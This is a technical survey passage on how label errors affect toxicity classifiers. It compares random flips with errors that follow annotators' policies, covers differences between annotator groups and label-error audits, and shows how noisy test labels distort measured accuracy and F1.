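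Neither paper compares random and rule-made errors on the same data, and the datasets differ greatly in size. The English set had 108,000 training texts, the Hausa set 2,045 and the Yorùbá set 1,340. With four classes and 70% random errors, the probability of the correct label is 0.07 higher than that of each wrong label. By the inverse-square rule, the English set was still equivalent to roughly 480 clean texts at that error rate. If the errors in the other two sets had been random but equally frequent, the Hausa set would have been equivalent to about 280 clean texts and the Yorùbá set to about 500.

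Random errors might therefore have hurt BERT badly in Hausa too, because there was so little data. The African-language experiments also used a multilingual version of BERT. The losses show that rule-made errors can do great damage, but not that they do more damage than the same number of random errors.

BERT's behaviour during training is better evidence that the two kinds of error differ. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* measured the loss on each text when training stopped. With random errors on the English news, wrong labels had much higher losses than correct ones, and ranking texts by loss separated the two with an AUC above 0.9. The AUC was clearly lower with errors made by labelling rules. BERT learned these errors about as fast as the correct labels, probably because they followed from words in the text.

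### Errors copied from dissenting annotators

In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) create realistic errors at any chosen rate, using a dataset that records individual annotators' labels as well as the final ones. For "dissenting worker" noise, they pick one annotator at random and use that person's label wherever it differs from the final one, then add more annotators until they reach the target rate. For "dissenting label" noise, they pick individual dissenting labels at random from any annotator.

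Dissenting-worker noise resembles an annotation policy more closely than dissenting-label noise does, because its errors reflect one person's habits. Dissenting-label noise mixes the habits and mistakes of many people. With either kind of noise, only texts that people disagreed about can get a wrong label.

Suppose three people label 10,000 posts and disagree about 3,600 of them, roughly the proportion in the small test by Arhin and colleagues. Dissenting-label noise at 15% would mislabel 1,500 posts, all of them among the 3,600 disputed ones. Random flips at the same rate would mislabel about 960 of the 6,400 unanimous posts.

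Chong and colleagues compared errors taken from people with random and class-dependent errors on the same 1,827 tweets, in which a language model had to label each word's part of speech. They used eight noise levels from 0 to 20%. Measured on clean test labels, performance stayed high with random and class-dependent errors but fell steadily with human errors. They attribute the drop to human errors depending on the text, which lets a model learn them. This is the clearest evidence that human errors do more harm than random ones at the same rate, but part-of-speech tagging has many classes, so the human errors differed from random ones both in which words they affected and in which wrong label they gave.

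The same kind of noise can reduce accuracy much more on one dataset than on another. Agro and Aldarmaki applied it to the tweets and to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that a model sorts into three logical relations. At noise rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, BERT's accuracy on the tweets fell from 91.0% to 82.1%, 74.5% and 73.0%. On SNLI it fell less, from 85.0% to 84.8%, 83.8% and 82.0%.

At 10% noise, BERT lost 9 points on the tweets, nearly as much as it would have lost if it had learned every wrong label and repeated the same mistakes on the test data. Agro and Aldarmaki suspect that the loss was smaller on SNLI because many of its labels were debatable from the start. SNLI also had 363,043 training examples, about thirty times as many as the tweet dataset.

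Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, ran a same-rate comparison with two classes, which makes it more relevant to toxicity. Their dataset, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers that language models wrote from a given source text. A classifier has to decide whether the source supports the answer. Chen and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on labels with 15% errors of each kind and tested it on clean labels:

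| Training labels | F1, unsupported answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 73.2% |
| Dissenting label | 0.632 | 68.4% |
| Dissenting worker | 0.638 | 69.8% |

Chen and colleagues report no significant difference between random and text-dependent errors, and their F1 scores support this. But they write in their introduction that text-dependent errors are the ones that significantly hinder detection, and the accuracy results give that claim some support. Random flips did not lower accuracy, while the dissenting labels lowered it by three to four points.

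The F1 and accuracy columns may disagree because Chen and colleagues chose the model's cut-off to maximise F1, so accuracy depends partly on where that cut-off fell. In a dataset of this size, differences of a few points could also be chance. Noise had little room to lower F1, since labelling every answer unsupported would already give a score of about 0.52. The most cautious reading is that one person's consistent dissent did roughly as much harm here as random flips at the same rate.

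### A case where random errors did more harm

Random errors did more damage than patterned ones in a study of brain recordings. Mouches, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Automated interictal epileptic spike detection from simple and noisy annotations*, trained two neural networks to find epileptic spikes, which are brief bursts of abnormal brain activity. The networks classify windows a fifth of a second long as containing a spike or not. As in toxicity classification, there are two classes and one is rare.

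Experts reviewed the original annotations and rejected 1,229 of the 3,323 marked spikes, or 37%. They also added missed spikes, which brought the corrected total to 4,664. Training on the corrected annotations hardly improved either network's F1 score on ten new patients. The best scores were only 0.46 and 0.44.

Mouches and colleagues then introduced random errors at the same nominal rate by removing the label from 37% of the spikes and giving it to an equal number of randomly chosen windows without a spike. Both networks did worse than with the original annotations. Their performance began to drop sharply once random errors passed 10%.

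The original annotations probably contained at least as many errors as the random version. They included 1,229 false spikes and missed about 2,570 real ones, or roughly 3,800 wrong labels. Corrupting 37% of 4,664 spikes and an equal number of other windows gives about 3,450 errors for the random version.

Mouches and colleagues conclude that the original errors often resembled true spikes. A false spike with nearly the right shape still gives a network useful information, but a random window may look nothing like a spike. Random corruption also removes the label from some of the most typical spikes. Training gave extra weight to the rare class, which probably increased the effect of each false spike.

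The 37% is measured against the number of spikes, not all windows, so it is not a noise rate in the usual sense. Applied to the 10,000 example posts, the same procedure would remove the toxic label from 651 of the 1,760 toxic posts and add it to 651 harmless ones, for a noise rate of 13%. The comparison also rests on three training runs per noise level, and their results varied widely at high noise levels.

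The brain recordings fit Oyen and colleagues' argument that label errors on clear-cut cases do the most harm. Random flips change the labels of many clear-cut cases, while careful annotators mostly disagree on doubtful ones, where the reference label may itself be wrong.

A topic exemption relabels clear-cut cases every time. The tests on TRIVIA+ and on the brain recordings did not include such errors, so their results do not show that an exemption would do as little harm as ordinary disagreement among annotators.

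### Between random and worst-case errors

Learning theory also considers errors chosen by an opponent who wants the classifier to fail. In what Diochnos calls malicious classification noise, chance picks the posts and the opponent decides whether to flip their labels. The amount of data that suffices for random flips also suffices here if one of the candidate classifiers matches the reference labels exactly and the learner picks the candidate with the fewest disagreements with the training labels. The opponent can only flip a label or leave it correct, and a correct label never gives a bad classifier an advantage over the right one.

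This result supports assigning posts to annotators at random when they follow different policies. Suppose each post goes to one randomly chosen annotator, and 30% of posts go to somebody who exempts politics. Because the assignment is random, that person's policy cannot make the task harder than random flips at 30% would. Of the 138 toxic political posts in the running example, about 41 would get the wrong label, too few to outweigh the correct labels on similar posts. If the same person labelled everything in the politics section, all 138 would be wrong and the classifier would learn the exemption. Random assignment gives much less protection if most annotators share the exemption.

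In this example, the exemption makes only 0.4% of the labels wrong, but the guarantee compares it with random flips at 30%. The guarantee therefore sets a limit on the harm but does not show which kind of error is worse at the same noise rate.

An opponent who can also choose which posts to mislabel does more harm, because mislabelling just over half of a group of similar, clear-cut posts makes the classifier wrong about the whole group. With 138 wrong labels, such an opponent could cause almost 276 lasting errors. The same number of wrong labels causes 138 lasting errors under the politics exemption and none when the flips are random, given enough data.

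### What equal rates would do to the Pleroma result

The Pleroma exemptions reduced macro-F1 by 4.7%, compared with 11.9% for 25% random flips, but they changed far fewer labels. Only about 12% of posts on a typical server were toxic, so no exemption could have changed 25% of the labels there. The comparison therefore requires finding how large an exemption would do as much harm as the random flips.

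Suppose 1,215 of 10,000 posts are toxic, the average share on Pleroma, and a community exempts topics that contain 35% of the toxic posts. This makes 425 labels wrong, a noise rate of 4.3%. A classifier that learned the exemption perfectly would have a macro-F1 of 0.88 against the original labels, a loss of about 12%. Real classifiers also make other errors, but the loss is similar. If a classifier caught 850 of the toxic posts and flagged 300 harmless ones, losing 35% of its correct detections while keeping its false alarms would lower its macro-F1 from 0.84 to 0.74.

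By this calculation, an exemption that makes 4.3% of labels wrong does as much harm as randomly flipping 25% of labels. Random flips at 4.3% would have done less harm, because macro-F1 fell gradually as the flip rate rose. The exemption is therefore more harmful than random flips at the same error rate, which reverses the ordering seen when the rates differ.

By the same arithmetic, about 190 wrong labels in 10,000, or 1.9%, would produce the measured loss of 4.7%. That number is close to the rough estimate of how many labels the exemptions changed. Each wrong label therefore seems no less harmful when the errors are consistent, unless the test labels follow the exemption too.

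These figures are calculations, and no published experiment appears to have tested them on human toxicity labels. Such an experiment would need a dataset that records who gave each label. Researchers could replace a fixed share of the final labels with labels from annotators who follow a different policy, flip the same number at random in a second copy of the data, and train the same model several times on each version. A third version should flip as many toxic and as many harmless labels as the policy does, but at random within each class. Ordinary random flips mostly change the labels of harmless posts, whereas an exemption changes only those of toxic posts. Without the third version, researchers couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the topic of the relabeled posts or from their class.

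## Classifiers trained on the labels of different groups of people

People disagree a lot about toxicity, yet the overall scores of classifiers trained on different groups' labels usually differ by only a few points. Members of the same group also disagree with each other, and the groups differ very little on most comments. The gaps are larger on some subjects, such as sexuality, where two classifiers with similar overall scores can make opposite decisions. The experiments show how much real differences between annotators matter, but they did not include random flips, so they cannot show whether those differences do more harm than careless labeling.

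### How much toxicity labels vary

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Participants rated comments in sets of 20 on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Each comment got five ratings, which were identical for only 15% of comments.

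Raters would disagree less about ordinary comments, because Kumar and colleagues deliberately favoured comments that people find hard to agree on. Half of their sample had Perspective scores between 0.5 and 0.8. In a pilot with 800 comments, raters agreed 90% of the time on comments scoring below 0.1 but only 65% of the time on those scoring between 0.5 and 0.6. A five-point scale also leaves more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no label.

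Kumar and colleagues then estimated how each trait changes the odds that somebody rates a comment at least "moderately toxic", with the other traits held constant. The last column of the table applies each ratio to a comment that 30% of the comparison group would call toxic:

| Trait | Comparison group | Odds ratio | Share who would call the comment toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 44% |
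| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Woman | Man | 0.95 (not significant) | 29% |
| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

Even with the largest ratio, most people in both groups would call this comment non-toxic, so a majority vote would usually give it the same label whichever group the annotators came from.

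These ratios average over all kinds of comments, so they can show that one group is stricter than another but not that the groups object to different things. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) looked for differences in what people object to. They asked 641 Americans to rate five posts with anti-Black content, five harmless posts in African American English, and five posts with swearing that insults nobody. The participants also answered questionnaires about their beliefs.

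The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). Conservatives also rated these posts as less racist than liberals did (−0.44), but they found swearing slightly more offensive (0.17). People who scored higher on the scale of racist beliefs rated the posts in African American English as slightly more racist (0.09). Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation in ratings associated with racist beliefs, which is about a third for the anti-Black posts and under 1% for the dialect posts.

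This pattern resembles a partial exemption for one kind of content combined with stricter treatment of another, and no single change of cut-off can reproduce it.

Annotators' race mattered less than their beliefs. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts as more offensive than white participants did, by 0.30 standard deviations, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found those posts or how offensive they found the dialect. A racially balanced pool of annotators could therefore still lean heavily towards one annotation policy.

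In a second study of 571 posts, each with six ratings, Sap and colleagues compared the ratings with Perspective's scores. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). This is weak evidence that a general-purpose classifier may already follow one group's policy more closely than another's.

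Kumar and colleagues tested whether moving Perspective's cut-off could match different people's preferences about which comments to see. The best single cut-off for everyone was 37% accurate. Separate cut-offs for demographic groups were 36% to 44% accurate, and a separate cut-off for each person averaged 68%. Kumar and colleagues describe the last result as an 86% improvement and recommend tuning the cut-off by person rather than by group.

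Most of that improvement probably reflects a poor starting point. Kumar and colleagues chose the cut-offs to maximise F1. The shared cut-off had a precision of 35% and an accuracy of 37%, so it probably flagged nearly every comment. In that case, flagging nothing would have been right about 65% of the time. They also appear to have chosen each person's cut-off on the same few comments they used to score it. Anyone who wanted to hide nothing got a cut-off of 1.0, which is almost bound to be right. Individuals may well differ more than groups do, but this comparison is weak evidence for it.

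### Men's and women's labels

Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, trained separate classifiers on labels given by men and by women. They used a public dataset of comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, each rated by about ten crowdworkers. For each comment, they randomly drew ten ratings given by men, allowing repeats, and averaged them. They did the same with women's ratings and with a balanced mix of both. They repeated the draw to make ten training sets of each kind, then trained a logistic regression on each set, using single words and word pairs as features.

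The two groups' labels differed little on average. On a scale with five steps, women's ratings were 0.043 steps less toxic than men's. The table shows what share of the toxic comments the classifiers caught:

| Training labels | Toxic by men's test labels | Toxic by women's test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Men's | 46% | 42% |
| Women's | 47% | 43% |

Changing the training labels moved the result by one percentage point, while changing the test labels moved it by four. Classifiers trained on women's labels caught one percentage point more whichever group's labels were used for testing, so they had no special advantage in matching women's judgements.

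In Binns and colleagues' results, both kinds of classifier missed comments that women found toxic more often than comments that men found toxic, while false alarms were about equally common by both groups' test labels. Binns and colleagues call both kinds potentially unfair to women, but the reason they give, that the classifiers more often flag comments that women find harmless, does not match these results.

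Some of the four-point gap may come from random noise in women's labels rather than from a different policy. Only 29% of the crowdworkers were women and 56% were men, so a typical comment may have had ratings from three women and six men. Drawing ten ratings from three women doesn't add new opinions, and chance affects an average of three people's ratings more than an average of six. Women also agreed with each other slightly less than men did, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement similar to Fleiss' kappa) of 0.47, against 0.49 for men.

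The classifiers trained on mixed labels fit this explanation. They caught more toxic comments than the other classifiers on all three sets of test labels, including the single-gender ones. If policy were the main difference between the groups, mixing the labels should have produced results between those of the single-gender classifiers. But mixed panels contain more different people, so their averages are less noisy.

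### Labels from the people a comment is about

Most Wikipedia comments have no particular connection with gender, and a group's labels might matter more when the comments are about that group. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues recruited three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 comments from news sites. The comments were chosen so that a third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither.

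The pools were about equally strict. LGBTQ raters had 1.04 times the control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic, and African American raters did not differ significantly from the control pool. The pools differed more on some narrower questions. For example, African American raters had 1.4 times the control pool's odds of seeing a threat in a comment.

The ratio of 1.04 is far below the 1.64 that Kumar and colleagues found for LGBTQ+ people, and the hiring process may explain part of the gap. Goyal and colleagues' raters had to answer at least 75% of their screening questions correctly, and they saw an explanation whenever they got one wrong, so they had learned a shared policy before they started. Kumar and colleagues' participants used their own idea of toxicity. The comments were also different, so the screening is only a plausible cause. If screening did lower the ratio, companies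 that train and test their annotators remove some differences of policy before any classifier is trained on the labels.

Pools with similar average strictness can still disagree about individual comments. On about 12% of comments, the average rating of the African American or LGBTQ pool differed from the control pool's by at least one step on a four-step scale. The differences went in both directions about equally often. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with 49% of the comments on which the averages matched exactly.

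With panels of only five people, some of these gaps would arise by chance. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one step, the averages of two five-person panels from the same group would differ by at least a full step about 11% of the time. Goyal and colleagues did not compare two panels from the same group, so their 12% has no baseline. Comments about identity may also be more contentious within every group, which would make chance gaps more common for those comments too.

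Goyal and colleagues then trained one BERT model on each pool's labels. They tested all three on existing datasets, with labels that did not come from the three pools. The table gives the AUC:

| Test set | Control labels | LGBTQ labels | African American labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic comments | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck (test cases for hate speech) | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments (news-site comments) | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

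The model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels was the best of the three on the first two tests and the worst on the last. The model trained on African American raters' labels showed the reverse pattern. Labels from a targeted group therefore gave no consistent advantage. A difference in strictness alone would not change the AUC, so the models must have ranked comments differently. But Goyal and colleagues report only one model per pool, and some of the variation probably comes from chance in training.

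Differences on single comments can be much larger. One commenter supported LGBT rights and objected to the idea that gay marriage is a sin. The model trained on control labels scored this comment 0.52, and the model trained on LGBTQ labels scored it 0.12, so only the first would flag it at a cut-off of 0.5. Another commenter asked how gay people who do what is natural for them could be failing to love God. This comment also seems to defend gay people, but the control model scored it 0.39 and the LGBTQ model scored it 0.73, so only the LGBTQ model would flag it. Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the comments on which the models disagreed most, so they don't show how often such large differences occur.

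*ModelCitizens* contains a more direct test of whose labels to use. The dataset has 6,822 posts about eight groups, built from machine-written statements, many with machine-written replies around them. Three members of the group in question and three outsiders rated each post. The researchers trained the same language model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, on three versions of the labels, and tested it on 669 posts with group members' labels as the reference:

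| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' | 72.3% |
| Majority of members and outsiders | 74.9% |
| Group members' | 75.2% |

Training on group members' labels gave the highest score, but it beat merged labels by only two posts out of 669. It beat outsiders' labels by about 19 posts, or 2.9 points. That gap is suggestive but not conclusive, because each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points on a test set of this size. Training on outsiders' labels still raised the score by 8.0 points, compared with 10.9 for group members' labels.

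The gap is small even though members and outsiders gave different labels to 27.5% of all posts. Much of that disagreement may again be chance. If 30% of a group would call a post toxic, the majority votes of two three-person panels from that group would differ 34% of the time. A classifier can learn only the systematic part of the disagreement from the text, such as outsiders' tendency to overrate the toxicity of posts about Black people and underrate that of posts about Asians. Merging the labels should do little harm as long as members and outsiders agree on most posts, because a classifier trained on a mixture predicts the more common label for each kind of post.

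Accuracy also varied with the group a post was about. The model trained on members' labels classified 85.0% of posts about women correctly but only 67.6% of posts about Latinos. With roughly 80 test posts per group, each figure has a standard error of four or five points, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. *ModelCitizens* doesn't give this breakdown for the models trained on outsiders' or merged labels, so the 2.9-point difference could come from a slight loss on every group or a large loss on one or two.

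### Disputed posts in HateXplain

Researchers can also look for differences of policy without knowing who the annotators are, by examining where they disagree. In HateXplain, three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that the three disagreed on 950 of the dataset's 1,892 test posts. On 405 of these 950 (42.6%), the only dispute was whether the post was hateful or offensive.

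Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that disagreement concentrates at the boundary between offensive and hateful. That boundary accounts for 42.6% of two-way disputes, which is not very striking by itself, since an even split among the three possible pairs of labels would put 33% in each. The significance test they cite supports a different claim, that the disagreement rate depends on a post's final label. Annotators disagreed on 68% of offensive posts, 51% of hateful posts and 36% of normal ones. A higher rate for offensive posts is expected, because "offensive" is the middle category and can be confused with the label on either side.

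If hateful and offensive posts both count as toxic, disputes between those two labels don't affect a classifier that only separates toxic posts from non-toxic ones. The other 545 disputed posts, 29% of the test set, still matter because at least one annotator labeled each of them normal and at least one did not.

A BERT model trained on majority labels correctly classified 80.1% of the posts that annotators agreed on but only 57.9% of those they disagreed on. When annotators disagreed over whether a post was hateful or offensive, the model's wrong answers had an average confidence of 71%, so a moderator could not have relied on low confidence to find them. Training on the share of votes for each label, or with a separate output for each annotator, did not close the accuracy gap.

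Muhumuza and colleagues treat the 22-point drop as a failure that majority voting causes. But accuracy would fall on disputed posts even with a perfect model and annotators chosen at random from one population. Suppose 60% of all annotators would call a certain kind of post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. The best possible prediction for every such post is "hateful". A panel of three agrees on "hateful" with probability 0.216 and on "offensive" with probability 0.064, so the model matches 77% of the unanimous panels. Panels split two to one in favour of "hateful" with probability 0.432 and in favour of "offensive" with probability 0.288, so the model matches only 60% of the split ones. In general, if a share $p$ of annotators prefers the more common of two labels, the best model's accuracy is

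$$\frac{p^3}{p^3+(1-p)^3} \text{ on agreed posts and } p \text{ on disputed posts.}$$

All the posts in this example are equally hard, so the 17-point gap arises only because a split panel's majority is more likely to be unrepresentative. The drop from 80% to 58% therefore shows that the labels of disputed posts are unreliable, but not why annotators disagreed.

Annotators may disagree because they draw the line in different places, which would be a difference of policy. The posts may also be ambiguous, for instance when a reader cannot tell whether the writer is joking, or some annotators may have made mistakes. Muhumuza and colleagues argue against mistakes as the explanation, using data from HateXplain, whose annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 73% of the pairs that split between hateful and offensive, the words both annotators highlighted made up at least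 30% of the words either highlighted. The average overlap was 0.59, about the same as for pairs who gave the same label (0.57).

Most annotators who disagreed had noticed the same words, so it is unlikely that many of them overlooked a slur, although someone can notice the right words and still misremember the definition of "hateful". The overlap is weak evidence about whether they disagreed because they followed different policies or because the text was ambiguous, since two people can read the same sentence and guess differently at the writer's intention.

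Muhumuza and colleagues write in the conference abstract that annotators disagree because they hold different values. In the paper, they claim only that the pattern is consistent with different thresholds, and they acknowledge that three labels per post cannot rule out noise. *The Reliability Fallacy* (2025) instead interprets the same dataset as a case of ambiguous posts that majority voting turns into noisy labels.

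Each annotator's record would be better evidence. At least 106 of HateXplain's annotators labelled 50 or more training posts. If some of them nearly always chose "offensive" when a post's other two annotators chose "hateful", and others nearly always did the opposite, then they probably had different thresholds. If the same annotators dissented in both directions, ambiguity or carelessness would be more likely. Asking them to label the posts again could help distinguish ambiguity from carelessness. Muhumuza and colleagues do not report such a check, although they used the annotators' identities to train one of their models.

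### Audits that count label errors

Some labels are plainly wrong, and dataset audits can estimate how many. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) audited 11 datasets for training language models to be harmless, and found and corrected errors in an average of 6.16% of the labels. The sources include Jigsaw's Civil Comments, two collections from Anthropic, and BeaverTails and SafeRLHF from Peking University. If 6.16% of labels were wrong at random, a classifier would need about 30% more training data to make up for the errors.

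Checking every label by hand would be too expensive, so auditors use software to find suspicious ones. These tools often compare a post's label with the labels of similar posts or with a trained model's prediction. *AQuA* (2023), a benchmark for such tools, notes that many of them assume only a small share of labels is wrong and that errors do not depend on the content. Differences in annotation policy can violate both assumptions.

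The politics exemption shows what can go wrong. The running example has 138 toxic posts about politics. Suppose some annotators follow the exemption and label these posts non-toxic, while the rest label them toxic, and a tool flags whichever label is less common among similar posts:

| Annotators who follow the exemption | Posts labelled non-toxic | Posts labelled toxic | Labels that the tool flags as errors |
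|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | 124 | The 14 that follow the exemption |
| 60% | 83 | 55 | The 55 that ignore the exemption |
| 100% | 138 | 0 | None |

Each of these annotators labeled correctly by their own standard. In the first two rows, the tool treats labels that follow the less common policy as errors, whichever policy that is. In the last row, it finds no errors, although all 138 labels are wrong if Perspective's labels are the reference. An audit can therefore overestimate the error rate by counting minority policies as errors, or underestimate it by missing policies that nearly all the annotators share.

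Zhu and colleagues report that models improve markedly when trained on corrected labels. This improvement does not show whether the flagged labels were mistakes, because removing a minority policy from the training labels will also raise the score if the test labels follow the majority policy.

Human checkers can catch some of the correct labels that an algorithm wrongly flags as errors. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), crowdworkers reviewed flagged labels, and the researchers counted separately the cases in which the original label was right and those in which the checkers could not agree. This works well for labeling digits in pictures, but people who check toxicity labels apply their own policy about what counts as toxic. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) cites evidence that feminist and anti-racist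 activists systematically disagree with crowdworkers about hate speech. If activists had supplied 5% of a dataset's labels, an audit would probably flag many of those labels, and crowdworkers would probably confirm them as errors.

An auditor who knows which annotator gave each label can look for signs of a systematic annotation policy. If a few annotators gave most of the flagged labels on one topic, and all of those labels differ from the majority in the same direction, the annotators were more likely following a policy than being careless. Correcting the labels would then mean choosing between their policy and the majority's.

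## How the choice of test labels changes the result

Whether a classifier is robust to a change in its training labels depends on the labels used to test it. If a community exempts political comments from its toxicity policy, a classifier trained on that community's labels will score worse when tested on Perspective's labels and better when tested on the community's own.

### Training on one policy and testing on another

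In the running example, Perspective labels 1,760 of the 10,000 posts toxic, and the community that exempts politics labels 1,622 toxic. Suppose two imperfect classifiers, one trained on each set of labels, behave identically on every other topic, where each catches 1,300 toxic posts and flags 300 harmless ones. The classifier trained on Perspective's labels also flags 110 of the 138 toxic political posts, and the other flags none of them. Their macro-F1 scores are:

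| Trained on | Tested on Perspective's labels | Tested on the community's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective's labels | 0.887 | 0.868 |
| The community's labels | 0.864 | 0.885 |

Training on the exemption lowers macro-F1 by 0.023 in the first column and raises it by 0.017 in the second. When each classifier is tested on the policy it was trained on, the scores are 0.887 and 0.885, so the exemption seems to make no difference. All three results are correct, and the 4.7% loss on Pleroma could reflect the first result or the third, depending on its test labels.

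A public benchmark usually has one set of labels, so it covers only one column. On a benchmark with Perspective's labels, the community's classifier has a recall of zero on political posts and looks defective, although it does what the community wants.

The opposite problem arises when the training and test labels share a bias. Researchers often split one labelled dataset into a training set and a test set, so the same annotators label both. Suppose those annotators mistake 200 harmless posts in an unfamiliar dialect for insults. An otherwise perfect classifier has a macro-F1 of 1.0 if it copies this mistake and 0.97 if it correctly labels the 200 posts as harmless. A larger test set from the same annotators would not reveal the problem.

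Wich, Al Kuwatly and Groh (2020), in *Investigating Annotator Bias with a Graph-Based Approach*, filled in a larger version of this grid with real labels. They used Wikipedia comments that about ten crowdworkers each had checked for personal attacks. An algorithm grouped the crowdworkers by how often they agreed with each other, and the researchers kept the four groups with at least 250 members. They then trained a small relative of BERT on each group's majority labels and tested it on every group's labels. The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage for one of their two main ways of measuring agreement:

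| Trained on | Everyone's test labels | Group 1's | Group 2's | Group 3's | Group 4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's labels | 85.3 | 78.2 | 73.3 | 74.6 | 78.8 |
| Group 1's | 85.8 | 78.8 | 75.1 | 74.6 | 79.6 |
| Group 2's | 84.4 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 75.2 | 79.0 |
| Group 3's | 85.0 | 77.9 | 74.4 | 74.2 | 78.5 |
| Group 4's | 85.6 | 78.6 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 79.1 |

Changing the test labels moved a classifier's score by up to 12 points, while changing the training labels moved it by at most 3. Binns and colleagues also found that test labels had a larger effect than training labels when they used labels from men and women.

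If the groups followed clearly different policies, each classifier should do best on its own group's labels. That happened for groups 1 and 2 but not for groups 3 and 4, and group 3's classifier was the worst of the five on group 3's labels. So much of the drop probably comes from chance errors in the test labels. Each comment has about ten ratings spread over several groups, so each group's majority label depends on only a few people. Wich and colleagues likewise attribute the high scores in the first column to the larger number of annotators behind those labels.

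### Random errors in the test labels

Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of posts, and somebody flips 10% of the test labels at random. The share of test labels that it matches follows from the same reasoning as for noisy training labels:

$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86.$$

If 10% of the test labels are flipped at random, the measured accuracy of a classifier that is 95% accurate falls to 86%, although its decisions have not changed. A perfect classifier would score 90%. If the flips are purely random and the flip rate $\eta$ is known, the true accuracy $a$ can be calculated from the measured accuracy $a'$ as $a = (a' - \eta)/(1 - 2\eta)$. In this example, that gives $0.76/0.8 = 0.95$.

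The F1 score falls further when toxic posts are rare. Suppose the 95% classifier catches 1,510 of the 1,760 toxic posts and flags 250 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.86 on the toxic class and a macro-F1 of 0.91. After the flips, 2,408 posts in the test set are labeled toxic, but 824 of them are harmless. The classifier correctly does not flag most of those 824, and each of these now counts as a miss. Its F1 on the toxic class falls to 0.66 and its macro-F1 to 0.79.

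The next table shows how a perfect classifier would score with 10% of the test labels flipped:

| Posts that are really toxic | Accuracy | F1, toxic | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 17.6% | 90% | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.15 | 0.55 |

In the last row, a classifier that flags nothing would score 0.47, only 0.08 below a perfect classifier. A team that sees a score of 0.55 might spend months trying to improve a model that makes no errors.

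Errors in test labels can cause most of a performance loss that seems to come from errors in training labels. *Evaluation of Protein-protein Interaction Predictors with Noisy Partially Labeled Data Sets* (2015) studied predictions of which proteins bind to each other, using data where between 0.4% and 10% of pairs were positive and some positive pairs were wrongly labelled negative. Correcting only the test labels brought measured performance close to its level when both training and test labels were correct. The model had been finding real interactions that were counted as false positives because their test labels were wrong. In *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance on Tabular Data* (2022), an extra 20% of wrong test labels lowered measured performance by up to about 10%.

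The same arithmetic suggests that the random flips on Pleroma affected only the training labels. If 25% of the test labels had flipped too, a typical classifier's macro-F1 would have dropped from 0.84 to about 0.58 even with clean training data, far below the 0.74 that Bin Zia and colleagues measured.

### Separating inconsistency from disagreement

Real test labels contain both careless slips and stable differences of opinion, and a majority vote hides both. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, separate them by using cases in which the same person labelled the same comment more than once. They define an annotator's "primary label" as the one that person would give most often over many attempts. Any other label counts as a slip. As with Arhin and colleagues' repeated labels, a slip rate of $p$ implies a self-disagreement rate of

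$$r = 2p(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}.$$

Jigsaw's Civil Comments data contain 100,696 such repeated labels. Gordon and colleagues grouped the comments by the share of their labels that were toxic, because people contradict themselves more often on ambiguous comments. In the 55% to 60% group, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a slip rate of 17.6%.

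The next step removes the slips, which pull the share of toxic labels toward one half. If a share $q$ of the labels on a comment are toxic, the share of annotators whose primary label is toxic is $(q-p)/(1-2p)$. A 60:40 split becomes about 65:35, and a comment with a few stray toxic labels becomes unanimous. Gordon and colleagues then draw ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and test a classifier against each, so the classifier gets credit in proportion to how many annotators agree with it.

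They applied this to a trained neural network and to an imaginary "oracle" that always predicts the majority label:

| Model | Test labels | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Majority vote | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Oracle | Individual labels, slips included | 0.697 | 0.710 | 0.413 |
| Oracle | Individual labels, slips removed | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |
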